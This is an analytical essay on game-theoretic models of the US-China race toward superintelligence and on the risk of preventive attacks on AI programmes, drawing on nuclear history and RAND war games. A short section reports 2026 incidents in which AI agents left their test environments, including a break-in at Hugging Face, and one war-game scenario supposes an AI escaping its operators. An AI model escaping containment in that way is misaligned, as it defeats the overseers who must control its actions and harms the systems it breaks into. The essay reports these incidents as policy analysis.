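How much danger a second racer adds depends on how a disaster would happen. If two projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent, close to the 0.2 in the example. Competition may also make each developer less careful. But if the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone, only the winner's precautions matter, and a second racer adds danger only by hurrying the winner. A second racer also adds less danger if all developers rely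 on the same flawed methods, because their projects would then tend to fail together.

### How sure can a state be that its rival will race?

The size of the disaster, D, cancels out of a state's decision only if the state is certain that its rival will race. In the example, with the risk still at 0.1 and D at 60, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 18 per cent. If D is 1,000, that threshold rises to 91 per cent.

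Tan says explicitly that the model starts with a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. Others dispute that starting point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and note that a state can influence what its opponent does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions used to justify racing, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that a race is extremely dangerous.

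A rival may also change course when it sees what the other side does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible. The equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither firm can improve on alone) fall into the same three ranges as in the two-state example. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels, and only pacing is when the danger is high.

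Pacing can survive there because a firm that pauses leaves its rival alone in front. The rival then controls how much danger both face, and if the danger is high enough, the rival has its own reason to stop. The two-state example works the same way if the states choose in turn. Suppose that D is 60 and the first state visibly holds back. The second compares 5 with 3 and holds back too, and the first can count on it doing so. Mistrust in the middle range therefore comes from each state having to choose without seeing what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

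Repeated choices have mixed effects. Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose a pace that they keep through many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any round with probability p, and the countries meanwhile earn ordinary returns from improving AI. If a country that accelerates alone earns an extra k per round, shared caution is stable when

**p·k < (1 − p)·(c − (0.5 − x)·(A − B))**

Let c be 20, so that the danger exceeds the advantage of being first by 4. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving each round, caution survives as long as k is below 4. If the chance is 10 per cent, it fails once k passes 0.44. A distant danger therefore does little to restrain a country that can profit from better products now. (The effect reverses if caution is the more profitable policy in the meantime.)

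Each country can also make its restraint conditional by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. The threat can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better each round by being cautious than by racing, but each must be able to detect cheating. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In this RAND model, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but a single round ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative dangers such as misuse, proliferation and AI with the wrong goals.

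### How many precautions a racer gives up

Developers can also race by dropping only some of their precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this choice. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

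The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity lowers the danger in every column, and in these cases so does having fewer teams. A higher μ would lower it too, because skill would then matter more relative to cutting corners. When every team has full information, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, which is 1, a lead of 0.3 lets it choose a safety level of 0.3. This is close to Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

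More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, but firms in their newer model can pause, watch their rivals and start again. Teams in the older model set their precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. Governments can revise their policies, so the newer model is the better guide to whether they should want to see each other's progress. The older one is a useful warning about the last weeks before a breakthrough, when there may be no time to respond.

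The model of Armstrong and colleagues has no separate measure of how bad a disaster would be, so enmity has to cover that too. At full enmity, a disaster is just as bad as a rival's victory. In the two-state example, that would put D at 10, where both sides race. Enmity falls as disaster gets worse relative to a rival's victory, and with D at 90 it would be 0.2. Compton's view therefore counts as low enmity in this model, however much he feared a Nazi victory.

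### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues give disaster a cost of its own. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the cost of losing control, C, be larger. A state can race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pause until it can build superintelligence safely. The laggard may still overtake, because nobody knows exactly what building superintelligence takes. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause when

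**C ≥ W·(1 − P)·(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1**

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The safety level of a racing state, s, is 0.85. B measures how much speed a state gains by cutting corners. For bitter rivals with good information, the paper sets W to 1 and B to 1.5. Its formulas then give these thresholds.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
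|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | C of at least 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | C of at least 3.6 | C of at least 16.4 |

When the two sides are equal, the same three ranges apply as before. When one side is well ahead, there is a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If both sides put C at 2, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. If both put C above 3.6, the laggard pauses as well. If this analysis is right and American developers keep a clear lead, Beijing would be harder to persuade to pause than Washington, and a unilateral American pause might not bring a Chinese one.

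The numbers depend heavily on assumptions. In this model, a pause removes all danger, which no real pause would do. The 15 per cent figure is the authors' own reading of expert surveys. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so perceptions of the danger can also fall, or at least lose their influence on policy.

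### If second place is bearable

In all these models, restraint gets harder as the gap between winning and losing grows. But there are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear-armed state in second place would lose everything. Suppose that in the two-state example winning alone is worth 6 instead of 10, and losing costs 2. Mutual restraint is then stable once D reaches 4, and a state refuses to join a racing rival once D passes 18. So a government that exaggerates the benefits of a lead makes restraint look less stable than it is.

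States could deliberately reduce the gap. Tan suggests a *windfall clause*, an agreement to share the gains from AGI with whoever comes second. To make a leader wait as long as the two states' joint interest requires, the share must be (1 − π)·D/(I + 2(1 − π)·D). With I at 10 and π at 0.9, it is one third when D is 100 and 48 per cent when D is 1,000, so the greater the danger, the closer the split must be to equal. But nobody could force the winner to keep its promise. An equal split of the economic gains would also do little for a government that mainly feared military defeat.

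Tan's other remedy is to make the leader pay a private penalty for unsafe deployment. Each state counts only its own loss of D, so the penalty must reach 2D to reflect both states' losses. Countries outside the race would suffer too, which would justify an even larger penalty. Because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect the penalty, the developer would have to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the loss from global ruin, though a smaller sum would still delay deployment somewhat. A government could impose such a deposit on its own companies, but no authority could impose one on both Washington and Beijing.

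### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Restraint is useful only if people use the time to learn how to control AI. Tan assumes they do, and models the chance of safe AGI as 1 − e^(−λτ) after τ years of research. At a learning rate λ of 0.2, that chance would be 63 per cent after five years and 86 per cent after ten. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge grows even while both firms pause.

Before arguing against a race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a serious objection from its supporters. Researchers may learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying advanced AI, and better systems may do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slower development would also slow safety work, and in the extreme case a pause would merely postpone the same danger. The objection is persuasive against stopping all work for decades, but weaker as a case for going as fast as possible.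 Developers could spend a year studying a model they have already built before training its successor. Funding can also speed up safety research without faster AI development. Kapelko proposes a broker that would arrange deals between laboratories and spend its fees on safety research, but warns that the scheme could backfire if the research also made AI more capable.

### More than two players

The models treat each country as one player with one set of interests. Tan notes that cancellation also holds with more players, because each would still suffer the same disaster. But mutual trust becomes harder. With D at 60, a state in the example holds back if the chance that a rival races is below 40 per cent. If it faces five foreign companies that could each start a race, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that at least one races is 41 per cent.

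Washington mostly relies on persuading its companies, so even a sincere American promise would leave Beijing wondering whether they would all comply. A government that can control its developers removes that doubt for the other side. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, so one that cares only about profits would take risks that the public would refuse. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians also compete with one another within each country, where the next election may matter more than a danger ten years away.

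### What the agent incidents changed

Each state may also believe that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, although at most one can be right. Tan shows that this belief gives a state an extra reason to lead, equal to D·(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. If a state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, and D is 1,000, the premium is 100. The disaster then no longer cancels out of the state's decision, and a larger disaster makes the state more eager to race.

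In 2026, AI agents left their test environments several times, most famously in the break-in at Hugging Face. These incidents are good evidence that current methods don't reliably keep agents where developers want them. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people stopped the agents and repaired the damage. They are mainly evidence about how likely a loss of control is, and provide little evidence about how bad the worst case would be.

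If both governments concluded that the chance of ruin was twice as high as they had thought, restraint would become easier. In the two-state example, that chance would rise to 0.2 with one racer and 0.4 with two. Mutual restraint would then be stable once D reached 15 instead of 40, and a state would refuse to join a racing rival once D passed 40 instead of 90.

Tan predicts that such "warning shots" will not slow the race unless they lead to penalties or sharing. The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call in September to slow frontier AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Company heads are therefore willing to discuss a joint slowdown,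 but they give up little by supporting one until their rivals agree, and critics have warned that government intervention could protect the firms already in front. Tan's prediction has so far held at least for the governments. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety, but Trump still promised not to slow down.

How a government responds to an AI incident depends largely on whom it blames. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an American company's models. An official in Beijing could take the incident as a warning about all advanced AI, or as proof that American developers are careless and that China should finish first. An official in Washington could reason that if American laboratories cannot contain their agents, Chinese ones will do worse. In the two-state example, suppose each state puts the risk of ruin at 0.1 from its own AI and 0.2 from its rival's. If both have an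 equal chance of winning the race and only the winner's AI matters, each expects that joining a racing rival will cut the risk from 0.2 to 0.15. Each would therefore join however large D is, believing that this made the world safer.

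## Power shifts and preventive attack

A state that fears losing an AI race can also attack its rival's programme before the race ends. German generals weighed a similar choice before the First World War. They expected the Russian army to be too strong for them by about 1917, and in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, reportedly told the foreign minister that Germany should fight before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the outbreak of war that August. Whether frontier AI could lead a government to reason like Moltke depends on how much power its leaders expect AI to shift, how quickly, and what losses they expect from an attack.

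### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and property, so two states could usually do better by agreeing on roughly the division that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fight instead. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* picks out two of his answers. One is that governments know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and have reasons to lie about both. The other is the *commitment problem*, in which a rising state cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength.

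A rising state may sincerely offer to keep to today's division of territory and influence. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand more, and no court can enforce its promise. The declining state foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are better. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies several explanations of war that had looked unrelated. This mechanism leads to war only if the shift in power is large and fast compared with what the rising state can concede today.

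In a competition over AI, China would be the declining state if American developers were about to reach AGI first, and the United States would be if it had AGI and China was about to catch up.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute an asset that yields an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream of income is then worth 10. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance from next year on. The winner keeps the whole asset for good, and fighting costs the declining state c. War is therefore worth 6 − c to the declining state now, and 2 − c next year.

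To avoid a war this year, the rising state can hand over at most this year's income, which is 1. From next year it will concede only as much as it must to prevent a war, which is 2 − c, or nothing if c is above 2. The best peace available to the declining state is worth

**1 + 0.9 × max(0, 2 − c)**

War now is worth 6 − c to the state and peace is worth 1, so it attacks whenever c is below 5. If c is 3, for example, war now is worth 3.

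Both states would prefer a deal to a war. If the rising state gave up this year's income and 0.23 in every later year, the declining state would get about 3.07, slightly more than from fighting. The rising state would keep about 6.93, compared with at most 4 from a war. But next year the rising state could stop paying without provoking an attack, because a war would then be worth −1 to its rival. The declining state knows this, so a promise of future payments does not stop it from attacking now.

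A promise would be more credible if breaking it led to punishment. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that want to restrain their AI programmes but cannot directly see whether the other complies. As AGI seems closer, there is less time left to punish a cheater, so the threat of punishment weakens. Only arrangements that tie what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved beforehand might still work. In the example, such an arrangement would have to make the rising state keep handing over its 0.23 a year after it no longer feared a war.

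The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by seven percentage points a year instead of 40 at once, it drops from 0.60 to 0.53 in the first year. With c at 3, a war is worth 3 if fought now and 2.3 if fought next year. Peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.3, or 3.07, which is just enough to prevent an attack. The same holds in every later year, so a decline that would cause a war if it happened at once can pass peacefully over six years.

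Nuclear weapons matter mainly because they raise c, the expected cost of war. If a conventional war costs 3 and nuclear retaliation would cost another 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance of retaliation raises the expected cost to 5 and removes the motive to attack. This is true even if the declining state is certain to lose its position, as long as it values that position far less than its cities.

A limited strike might bring the declining state much smaller losses than a war. With c at 3, keeping its present strength is worth 3 to that state next year, or 2.7 today, and it can extract nothing if the shift goes ahead. It should therefore accept losses of up to 1.35, including any risk of escalation, for a sabotage operation with an even chance of stopping the shift. If an operation only postponed the shift, the state would face the same choice later.

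### When the shift is only a belief

Nobody knows whether AGI would change the balance of power this much. Suppose c is 3 and the declining state thinks the shift has probability q. If the shift happens, the state can extract nothing from next year on. If it does not, the state still has a 0.6 chance of winning and can extract 3. Peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 3, which is 3.7 − 2.7q. War is still worth 3, so the state attacks once q exceeds about 0.26. The table gives the threshold for other values of c.

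| Cost of war (c) | Attacks once the believed chance of the shift exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 4.5 | 63% |
| 5 or more | Never |

If leaders expect a preventive attack to bring their country only moderate harm, they may attack over even a one-in-four chance that AGI will transform warfare. The attack would be just as destructive if AGI turned out to make little difference. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that such a transformation is doubtful, because armies adapt to one another in ways that deny easy victories even to a perfect intelligence. It also argues that preventive conflict should be unlikely as long as policymakers agree with this view. But they may not agree, and presidents hear more from people who build AI than from people who study military adaptation.

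Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a dilemma. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but saying little would leave them unprepared. Explaining is still the better choice, because a government that ignored AI for years might suddenly raise its estimate of q during a crisis, with little time to check it. Explaining could also let leaders hear the arguments for and against a decisive advantage at the same time.

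If a rising state's build-up is easy to see, the threat of attack may deter it from building. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), cited in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), argue that preventive wars therefore tend to happen when outsiders cannot tell what a state is doing. They use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. American leaders feared Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, which Saddam Hussein had largely abandoned but could not prove he had. AI programmes are even harder to observe from outside, so a government might attack to stop a crash programme that did not exist.

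### How strong the motive would be with AGI

Burdette and Demelash examine which variables affect the risk of preventive war and apply them to AGI, assuming that rapid progress continues. They consider three scenarios in which pressure for such a war might build and conclude that its probability is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

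The example suggests a reason for the second finding. A state that already had AGI would know how powerful it was, so its q would be close to 0 or 1. If AGI was as useful in war as some people expect, that state would also have a better chance of winning. A state trying to stop its rival from reaching AGI would have to act on a guess, against an enemy that might be about to become much stronger. If this is right, the United States is at least as likely as China to start such a war, because it is more likely to get AGI first.

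Experts disagree most about how large the shift would be. If Fearon is right about nuclear forces, it would be too small for most governments to risk a nuclear war over.

The pace of the shift also makes peace more likely, unless there is an intelligence explosion. In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Such a gradual change resembles the version of the example in which power shifts by seven points a year, while an intelligence explosion that changed the balance within months would be closer to the original version.

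A state also has little reason to attack if it expects to catch up. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the result, and put it to better use. An attack would then destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private laboratory. But if they thought the first state to reach AGI would stay ahead permanently, waiting to copy it would not help them catch up.

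An attack's success would depend on the target. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Crippling American AI would be much harder because it has many developers with many sites. Mueller considers China's AI sector more centrally controlled, which might make it somewhat easier to disrupt. Bombs would not destroy what researchers in either country know, and a developer could restore a model from a copy kept elsewhere. An attack would therefore only delay development, perhaps by months or a few years, but the delay would matter more to an attacker in a close race.

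All this makes an all-out preventive war look unlikely while both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues reached the same conclusion in a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. But Delaney thinks that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because a 3 per cent chance of war between nuclear powers is both low and significant. Delaney is also writing about superintelligence, which would shift power further than AGI as Burdette and Demelash define it. The case that war is unlikely is weakest for a limited or secret attack, which might look low-risk enough to try.

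### What players did in war games

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. Its designers want to know how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect leaders' willingness to take risks, and what eases or worsens the rivalry. They had played the game only a few times before publication, and they present what they learned as initial observations and hypotheses.

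In RAND's earlier "Day After AGI" exercises, participants played American officials during a single crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario about two rival "moonshots". Players who believed that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged more aggressive responses than those who did not. This fits the example, in which a higher q is enough to make a peaceful state attack.

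*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes another scenario, which RAND ran in six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials. American intelligence learns that China has a new AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs software flaws. The United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffers disruptions as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points towards Beijing but does not prove it is responsible, and the attacks could also come from an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

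Many of the players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their remaining access before they lost it, and some suggested stealing the model. Several were prepared to risk retaliation because they feared a permanent change in the balance of power, even though they knew little about what LING MAO could do or how American models compared with it.

LING MAO's first known act was to repair China's own computers, a clearly defensive use of an AI system. This alarmed the players because their country had been relying on the flaws that LING MAO fixed. A government that invests only in defence to reassure a rival may still shut down the rival's spying and make the rival feel that it is running out of time to act.

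These games are better evidence of how experienced people reason than of how likely an attack is. The cyber scenario included the closing window by design, so the players had to respond to one. Players also do not face the consequences of a war, so they might take more risks than a real president would. Nobody played the Chinese government in the cyber exercise, so the exercise could not show whether Beijing would have retaliated.

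### The American debate, 1945–1954

American leaders faced a clear power shift after 1945. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, but they expected the Soviet Union to build one and thought their country would then be vulnerable to a devastating attack for the first time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

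The debate grew more serious after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. NSC-68, a major review of American strategy completed in April 1950, considered a preventive war and rejected it. It concluded that a surprise atomic attack would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop its army from dominating most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find the idea repugnant. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disavowed the speech. The air force then suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests" in a week.

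President Eisenhower returned to the question of preventive war in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. He wrote to his secretary of state that, if the arms race went on indefinitely, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group advising the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the country consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became serious. Eisenhower told reporters that August that preventive war had become impossible, and by the end of the year his administration had rejected it in its official security policy.

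So the United States had a strong motive for nine years and did not attack. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that officials took preventive war more seriously than people later remembered, which makes their restraint more striking. In the example, a high cost of war and the doubts about victory that General Harmon's committee had raised can explain this restraint. Moral objections mattered too, but the example can include them only as part of the cost.

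The example also leaves out that the Americans slowed their relative decline without attacking, by building the hydrogen bomb and, after the Korean War began, roughly tripling their defence budget. A state that is losing its lead in AI can likewise spend more on chips, researchers and nuclear forces that are harder to destroy. This makes an attack less tempting, although it may alarm the rival.

### China's bomb, 1963–1964

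The Kennedy administration came closer to acting against China, which was far weaker than the Soviet Union. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a great menace, and he had the armed forces and the CIA study ways to stop its nuclear programme. In July 1963 he instructed Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. That September, officials discussed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader.

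In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack that would do serious political damage or carry high military risks. He expected Beijing to use its few weapons mainly to deter attacks on China. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September and decided against an unprovoked strike, but left open the option of attacking the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

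The decision looks wise in retrospect. A nuclear-armed China did not become more aggressive in the way Kennedy had feared, and within eight years President Nixon went to Beijing to seek its help against the Soviet Union. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, and an August 1964 estimate had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year. An air strike on the programme could have missed the uranium for the first bomb.

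Robert Johnson examined what the bomb would let China do and lowered the estimate of how much power would shift. Nobody could make such an estimate as confidently for AI, because no one has any experience of superintelligence, whereas governments had nearly two decades of experience with nuclear weapons by 1964.

### Attacks on states without the bomb

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, but none has bombed the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed rival to keep it from growing stronger.

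| Programme | What its rival did | Was the target nuclear-armed? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | American officials discussed an attack but made none | No |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States studied a strike and decided against it | No |
| China, 1969 | Soviet officials hinted at a strike but made none | Yes, with few weapons |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | No |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared for a strike and negotiated instead | Uncertain |
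| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | No |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites | No |

States that lacked a bomb were not always attacked. In 1994 the Clinton administration expected a strike on North Korea's reactor to start a war that would devastate Seoul, so it made a deal with the North instead. In the cases where a state was bombed, the attacker could expect to survive any retaliation. This supports the idea that the expected harm from a war determines whether a state attacks, though these are only a few cases, and governments may have ruled out other strikes without leaving a record.

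The attacks had mixed results. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret weapons programme, according to research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. American bombers missed much of that programme in the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors found it only afterwards. Syria did not rebuild its reactor or retaliate. Israel did not publicly acknowledge that raid until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to ignore it. The 2025 strikes on Iran caused heavy damage, but Iranian and American forces were fighting again in early 2026.

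After an attack, an AI programme would probably recover faster than a nuclear one because it could restart from saved models. It might also become more secretive and more closely tied to the army, as Iraq's nuclear programme did.

The nuclear record contains no case of a nuclear power believing that its rival would soon be able to disarm it. The closest is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan announced in March 1983. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and use the shield to stop their retaliation. They planned countermeasures and tried to negotiate limits, but did not attack. However, they had years to respond, and the shield never came close to working. If an intelligence explosion seemed to be under way, leaders might have neither the time to respond nor the reassurance of seeing the technology fail.

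### Chips and the oil embargo of 1941

A state can also deliberately cause a rival's decline by denying it something it needs. American chip policy aims at something like this, and the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that it could lead to conflict. Besides restricting exports, the Biden administration tried to keep China from making advanced chips itself. In April 2025 Washington also banned exports of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

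People who share this worry often point to Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and officials administered the freeze so strictly that it became a full oil embargo. Japan had been getting about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil reserves would last about two years, or 18 months in a war. Naval planners expected the Japanese fleet to shrink from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

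How much the embargo caused the war is disputed. On one view, it forced Japanese leaders to choose between fighting and giving up their conquests in China, which they would never do. On the other, Japan was already the aggressor. It had been at war in China since 1937 and entered southern Indochina knowing this might provoke the Americans. The embargo probably affected the timing of the attack more than Japan's aims. Many of Japan's leaders doubted they could win, but they went to war because the alternative looked worse to them. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel the same way.

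The example shows how denying China chips can create a motive for war. Suppose that China has an even chance of winning a war and would keep that chance if it could buy chips freely. With c at 3, war is worth 2 and peace 2.8, so China has no reason to attack. If controls cut its later chance of winning to 0.45, peace would be worth 2.35, still more than war. If they cut it to 0.3, peace would be worth only 1, and China would do better to fight. Milder or slower controls might therefore avoid the danger, but they would do less to preserve an American lead.

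Several differences weaken the parallel with the oil embargo. A country cut off from new chips only falls behind, whereas a fleet can't sail without oil. China can also get around some of the controls, and the US government has reversed its policy more than once, lifting the H20 ban within months. The most important difference is that Japan could hope to capture the oil it lacked, while an invasion of Taiwan would probably wreck its chip factories. The United States also now has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which it did not have under Roosevelt.

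The danger today may be greater than in 1941 in one respect, because China would not need to capture the factories. If the controls had cut it off from the factories' chips for good, stopping production would be enough to improve its relative position. Continuing to sell China some chips gives it a reason to leave the factories alone, but also helps its AI programme.

### A Taiwan crisis and fear of falling behind

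A crisis over Taiwan could make a preventive attack more tempting even if neither motive were strong enough alone. Suppose that war costs the declining state 5.5. The power shift then gives it no reason to attack, because a war is worth 0.5 and peace is worth 1. But suppose that there is also a chance w that its rival will start a war anyway, and that being struck first would cost it another 2. Waiting is now worth

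**w × (0.5 − 2) + (1 − w) × 1**

which is less than 0.5 once w passes 20 per cent. If the state did not fear falling behind, peace would be worth 1.45, and it would wait until w passed about 32 per cent. The fear of decline therefore makes it strike at a lower level of alarm. If Beijing expected an American AGI within a year or two, it might give up on a Taiwan crisis sooner, and Washington might read the same crisis as a cover for action against its laboratories.

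A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI facilities for other reasons. Mueller notes that either side might bomb the other's data centres or chip plants to force concessions or weaken its economy, even if AI did not cause the war. Such attacks would also add less danger once the two countries were already fighting, which is why President Johnson's advisers were willing to strike China's nuclear sites during a war but not before one. Developers' facilities near a conflict could therefore become targets even if neither government had planned a preventive strike.

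### Three ways to make an attack less attractive

Mueller starts from the fact that leaders with a motive to attack will do so only if they decide that attacking will serve them better than not attacking. He defines preventive attack broadly, to include missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and threats against researchers. He then sorts the ways of averting it into three approaches, which correspond to different parts of the example.

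He calls one approach "protect and preempt". A state can shoot down missiles, conceal its facilities, harden them, or spread its computing power so that no single loss would be crippling. These measures lower the attacker's chance of success. In the example, cutting that chance from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the value of a war from 3 to 1, which removes the motive. The defender has to spend most of the money and accept most of the slowdown in its AI development in advance, and an attacker can look for unprotected targets. A state could also try to destroy the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, but that would itself be a preventive attack and might start the war it was meant to avoid.

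Under "threaten and respond", the state raises c by promising to retaliate. This is cheaper, because the United States and China already have the forces. Responding in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might accept damage to its own AI programme if it could do worse damage to the leader's. Nuclear threats are credible against large attacks, but few people would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over the sabotage of one data centre. A clear red line makes a smaller threat more believable, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go. No threat works well against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

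"Reassure and reward" makes peace more valuable to the state that fears falling behind, for example through joint research or openness about what AI systems are for. This approach faces the commitment problem, since the leading state could withdraw the benefits later. Mueller recommends ongoing benefits that depend on good behaviour. He also warns that reputations change slowly, so Beijing would probably interpret a friendly gesture to fit what it already believed about American motives.

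These approaches can undermine one another. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear but improves its ability to attack, and fully protecting laboratories removes the reassurance that their vulnerability gives a rival. Mueller favours measures with few such side effects. Backup sites and spare electrical equipment threaten nobody, and better tools for tracing cyberattacks help deter attackers without increasing anyone's ability to attack.

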